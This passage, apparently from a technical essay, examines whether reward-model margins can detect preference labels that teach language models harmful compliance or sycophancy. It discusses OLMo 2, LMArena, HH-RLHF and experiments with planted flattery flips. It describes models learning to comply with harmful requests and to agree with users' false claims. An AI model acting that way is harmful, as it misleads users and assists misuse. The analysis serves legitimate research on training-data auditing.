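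Some models would probably give negative margins to comparisons that teach harmful compliance. OLMo 2 refused nearly all of these requests before DPO, so a label that prefers compliance contradicts what it had already learned. The training data also contained comparisons in which the chosen answer rightly refused, and Xiao and Aranguri found a group of them whose activation differences point away from the trait. If the chosen answer refused in most comparisons with harmful requests, a reward model trained on the dataset would learn to favor refusals, and labels for compliance would look like errors.

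The tuned model's behavior suggests the opposite for the implicit margin. The model complied with requests that weren't in its training data, so it had learned something general rather than memorizing a few bad labels. If DPO raised the chance of complying from 0.1% to 7%, the odds of complying would have risen about 75-fold. The implicit margin measures change from the starting model, so for a typical comparison that prefers compliance it would be positive (about 0.43 with $\beta = 0.1$), even though the model still refuses 93% of the time. A developer who flagged negative implicit margins after training would miss the comparisons that had changed the model.

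The source of the margin therefore decides the likely result:

| Source of the margin | Likely sign when compliance is labeled better | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model, relative to its starting model | Positive | DPO has moved the model toward complying |
| Starting model's own log-probabilities | Negative | The starting model nearly always refuses |
| Reward model trained on other parts of the same data | Positive or negative | It learns whichever choice is more common in similar comparisons |
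| Outside reward model | Positive or negative | It reflects another developer's policy on refusals |

Log-probabilities from the starting model look best in this table, but they can't distinguish comparisons that correct the model's behavior from ones that make it worse. They would also flag comparisons that teach the model to stop refusing safe requests, because those contradict its earlier behavior too.

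The flags might be of limited use even if they caught every harmful comparison. The toxicity judge got most of its effect from the first 3,000 comparisons, or 0.8% of OLMo 2's data. In the datasets that Djuhera and colleagues audited, including one of a similar kind, an outside reward model usually contradicted 20 to 30% of the labels. At that rate, a cutoff at zero would flag roughly 76,000 to 114,000 of OLMo 2's comparisons, and even if all 3,000 were included, they would make up at most 4% of the flags. A developer would then need a second method to find the harmful ones, and a toxicity judge or activation ranking could search the whole dataset without the flags.

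### When most people vote against refusals

The OLMo 2 labels came from a model, but labels from people can teach the same trait. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven preference datasets for features that predict which answer wins. They represented each answer as a list of numbers that captures its meaning and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks such a list into a few recognizable parts, to represent each difference with about four of 32 learned features. A language model put each feature into words, and a regression estimated how the feature affected an answer's chance of winning when both answers were the same length.

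On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, the strongest preference in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, however, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) similarly found that votes in its general arena data showed almost no preference for less harmful answers, while other datasets did favor them.

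These figures allow a rough calculation of where margin flags would fall. The 31 points are the difference between an answer's chance of winning when it refuses and when its rival does. If the effect is symmetrical, the complying answer wins about 65.5% of such comparisons and the refusal wins 34.5%. A calibrated reward model that saw only this feature would give the two kinds of label these margins:

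| Dataset | Complying answer wins | Margin when it is labeled chosen | Margin when the refusal is labeled chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 65.5% | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| HH-RLHF | 43% | −0.28 | 0.28 |

A cutoff at zero would flag the votes for refusal on LMArena and the votes for compliance in HH-RLHF. Deleting them would make a model trained on LMArena more compliant and a model trained on HH-RLHF less compliant. Real reward models use many more features, and some LMArena voters rightly rejected refusals of harmless requests. But Movva and colleagues note that votes against refusals often favor toxic content.

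Developers often mix preference datasets, and the labels that look wrong are then the ones in the minority across the combined data. If a developer pooled equal numbers of comparisons from LMArena and HH-RLHF, complying answers would win about 57% of the relevant comparisons, because the refusal feature appears in 16% of LMArena's comparisons and the harmful-request feature in 9% of HH-RLHF's. A reward model that couldn't tell the two sources apart would contradict every vote for refusal, including those that were in the majority in HH-RLHF.

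Movva and colleagues also relabeled harmful LMArena examples, which they found using the feature for votes against refusals. The safety score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose by 37%, and overall performance did not fall. Most of the votes they needed to change agreed with the majority, so a reward model trained on LMArena would tend to give them positive margins. A rule that reverses labels when the margin is negative would mostly have changed the votes for refusal instead.

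Flags can't detect a consistent preference for harmful compliance or flattery, because a margin only shows a conflict between one label and what the model has learned from others. The more consistent the preference, the more trustworthy its labels look. Ensembles and dataset maps don't help, because every model learns the preference early.

The labels that contradict the model are the minority's, such as those favoring refusals on PRISM, which reward models mostly had to memorize. To find the majority's unwanted labels, a developer needs a standard from outside the dataset, such as a written policy on refusals or trusted labels for the trait.

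### Do annotators prefer flattery?

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, means telling users what they believe or want to hear, even when it is false or unwise. It is harder to trace than harmful compliance because the preference for it is weaker and agreeing with the user is often correct.

The best-known evidence on flattery comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which used a language model to label features of the answers in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and estimated how well each feature predicted people's choices. With the other features held equal, matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and these two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

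Later work narrows the claim. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared answers in HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena (LMArena's earlier name), taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied in size between datasets. The largest differences often came from prompts where agreement was appropriate, so counting how often the more agreeable answer wins overstates how much flattery a dataset teaches. A developer who removed every comparison won by the more agreeable answer would also remove examples of the model correctly confirming what a user said.

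### From a slight preference to a strong trait

A slight preference can still have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how reinforcement learning amplifies it. They consider a prompt in which the user states something false, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Only comparisons between one answer of each kind can teach the reward model to favor agreement. For Bradley-Terry reward models, they measure the annotators' bias by the average log-odds over such comparisons:

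$$B(x) = E\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correcting answer preferred})}\right]$$

If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model learns them exactly, $B(x)$ equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. When this gap is positive, light optimization makes the language model agree more often. Under stronger optimization, a few answers with extreme rewards can reverse this effect.

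Suppose 60% of annotators prefer agreement in every such comparison. Agreeing answers then get a reward 0.41 points higher. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ on drift from the starting model, the ideal tuned model multiplies the odds of agreeing by $\exp(0.41/0.1)$, or about 58. If the starting model agreed with the false claim 20% of the time, the tuned one would agree 94% of the time. Real training stops short of this, but the calculation shows why a dataset with a slight lean can produce a strong trait.

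Because $B(x)$ averages log-odds rather than counting wins, a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer agreement in each of eight comparisons, but 95% prefer correction in each of two others. Agreement wins most of the comparisons, but the average is −0.43, so the reward favors correction. Whether a dataset teaches flattery may therefore depend on a few comparisons in which the correction was clearly better.

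The reward gap also equals the average margin of comparisons whose label prefers an agreeing answer to a correcting one, provided the answers come from the same distribution. A reward model that would make the language model more flattering therefore gives labels that favor flattery positive margins on average. A cutoff at zero will tend to miss those labels when they matter most and flag the labels that favor correction instead.

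Whether reward models favor flattery depends on the prompt. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, using the reward model to pick the best of several answers increased flattery, and picking from more answers increased it further. On the other prompts, picking answers this way reduced flattery.

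So for 60 to 70% of the prompts, the reward models scored correction higher on average, and their margins would tend to flag a label that ranked false agreement above it. This is the best evidence for using margin flags to catch flattery, but it comes from questions with known answers. When a user asks for an opinion on a business plan or a poem, a reward model has less basis for its score, and it is less clear what counts as flattery.

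Shapira and colleagues also suggest, but don't test, that annotators may prefer agreement because they share the user's misconception. If they are right, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, as in HH-RLHF. Asking the same annotator again would then confirm the flattering label, but an independent annotator might expose it.

### Margins tested on planted flattery

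Min and colleagues come closest to testing whether margins find labels that teach flattery. Besides planting length flips, they reversed 4.17% of the labels in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons so that the more flattering answer was marked as preferred. Two language models had rated each answer's flattery from 1 to 5, and labels were reversed only where the originally preferred answer scored lower, by less than 1.5 points. The researchers then trained a reward model on the altered data and compared several ways of finding the flips.

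One baseline, called confidence, ranks comparisons by how little probability the reward model gives to the chosen answer. This probability is $\sigma(m)$, so the ranking is identical to one from the lowest margin to the highest. Another baseline, entropy, depends only on the size of the margin and treats near ties as the most suspect. The table gives the chance that a planted flip ranks as more suspect than another comparison, then the share of other comparisons a developer would have to flag to catch 80% of the flips:

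| Ranking | Length flips | Flattery flips |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on a targeted validation set | 80%, 34% | 71%, 51% |
| Lowest margin (confidence) | 62%, 64% | 59%, 70% |
| Smallest margin (entropy) | 59%, 67% | 53%, 72% |

For flattery, the margin did only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. Catching 80% of the flips would mean flagging about 71% of the dataset, and 4.7% of the flagged comparisons would be flips, compared with 4.17% of the full dataset. Using influence instead would raise that share only to 6.4%, even though it was designed to detect flattery, with a validation set of comparisons in which the less flattering answer was better.

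The test put margins at a disadvantage. The reward model trained for four epochs on the labels it was checking, so it may have memorized some of the flips. Some reversed labels were also probably near ties, because the differences in flattery were small. Held-out margins might do better, but another of Min and colleagues' results suggests that they could fail in a different way. A reward model trained on the original labels correctly predicted 62.6% of held-out comparisons in which the annotator had chosen the less flattering answer, and 74.0% of those in which the annotator had chosen the more flattering one. A cutoff at zero would therefore flag 37% of the labels that discourage flattery and 26% of those that encourage it. After the planted flips, these shares became 44% and 26%.

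The two groups contained only 171 and 150 comparisons, so the first gap is not much larger than chance could produce. Verhoeven and colleagues also found the opposite pattern for a related trait, with worse held-out predictions when only the chosen answer accepted the user's framing. Held-out flags may therefore fall mainly on flattering choices for some datasets and kinds of flattery, and mainly on unflattering choices for others.

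Planted flips don't show how well any method finds natural ones, so Min and colleagues also had people judge comparisons without seeing the original labels. They disagreed with 55 of the 100 labels that influence scores ranked as most likely to teach flattery, compared with 33 of 100 random labels. For length, the figures were 47 and 13. The researchers did not repeat this check with the lowest-margin comparisons.

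Anyone who retrains a model without the flagged comparisons also needs a sound measure of flattery. Many tests count how often a model changes its answer after the user disagrees. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this count mixes how strongly the user's claim influences the model with how sure the model already was of its answer, and that training after the initial stage mostly changes the second. Deleting comparisons could make a model less sure of its answers, so that it changes them more often even if it is no more inclined to flatter.
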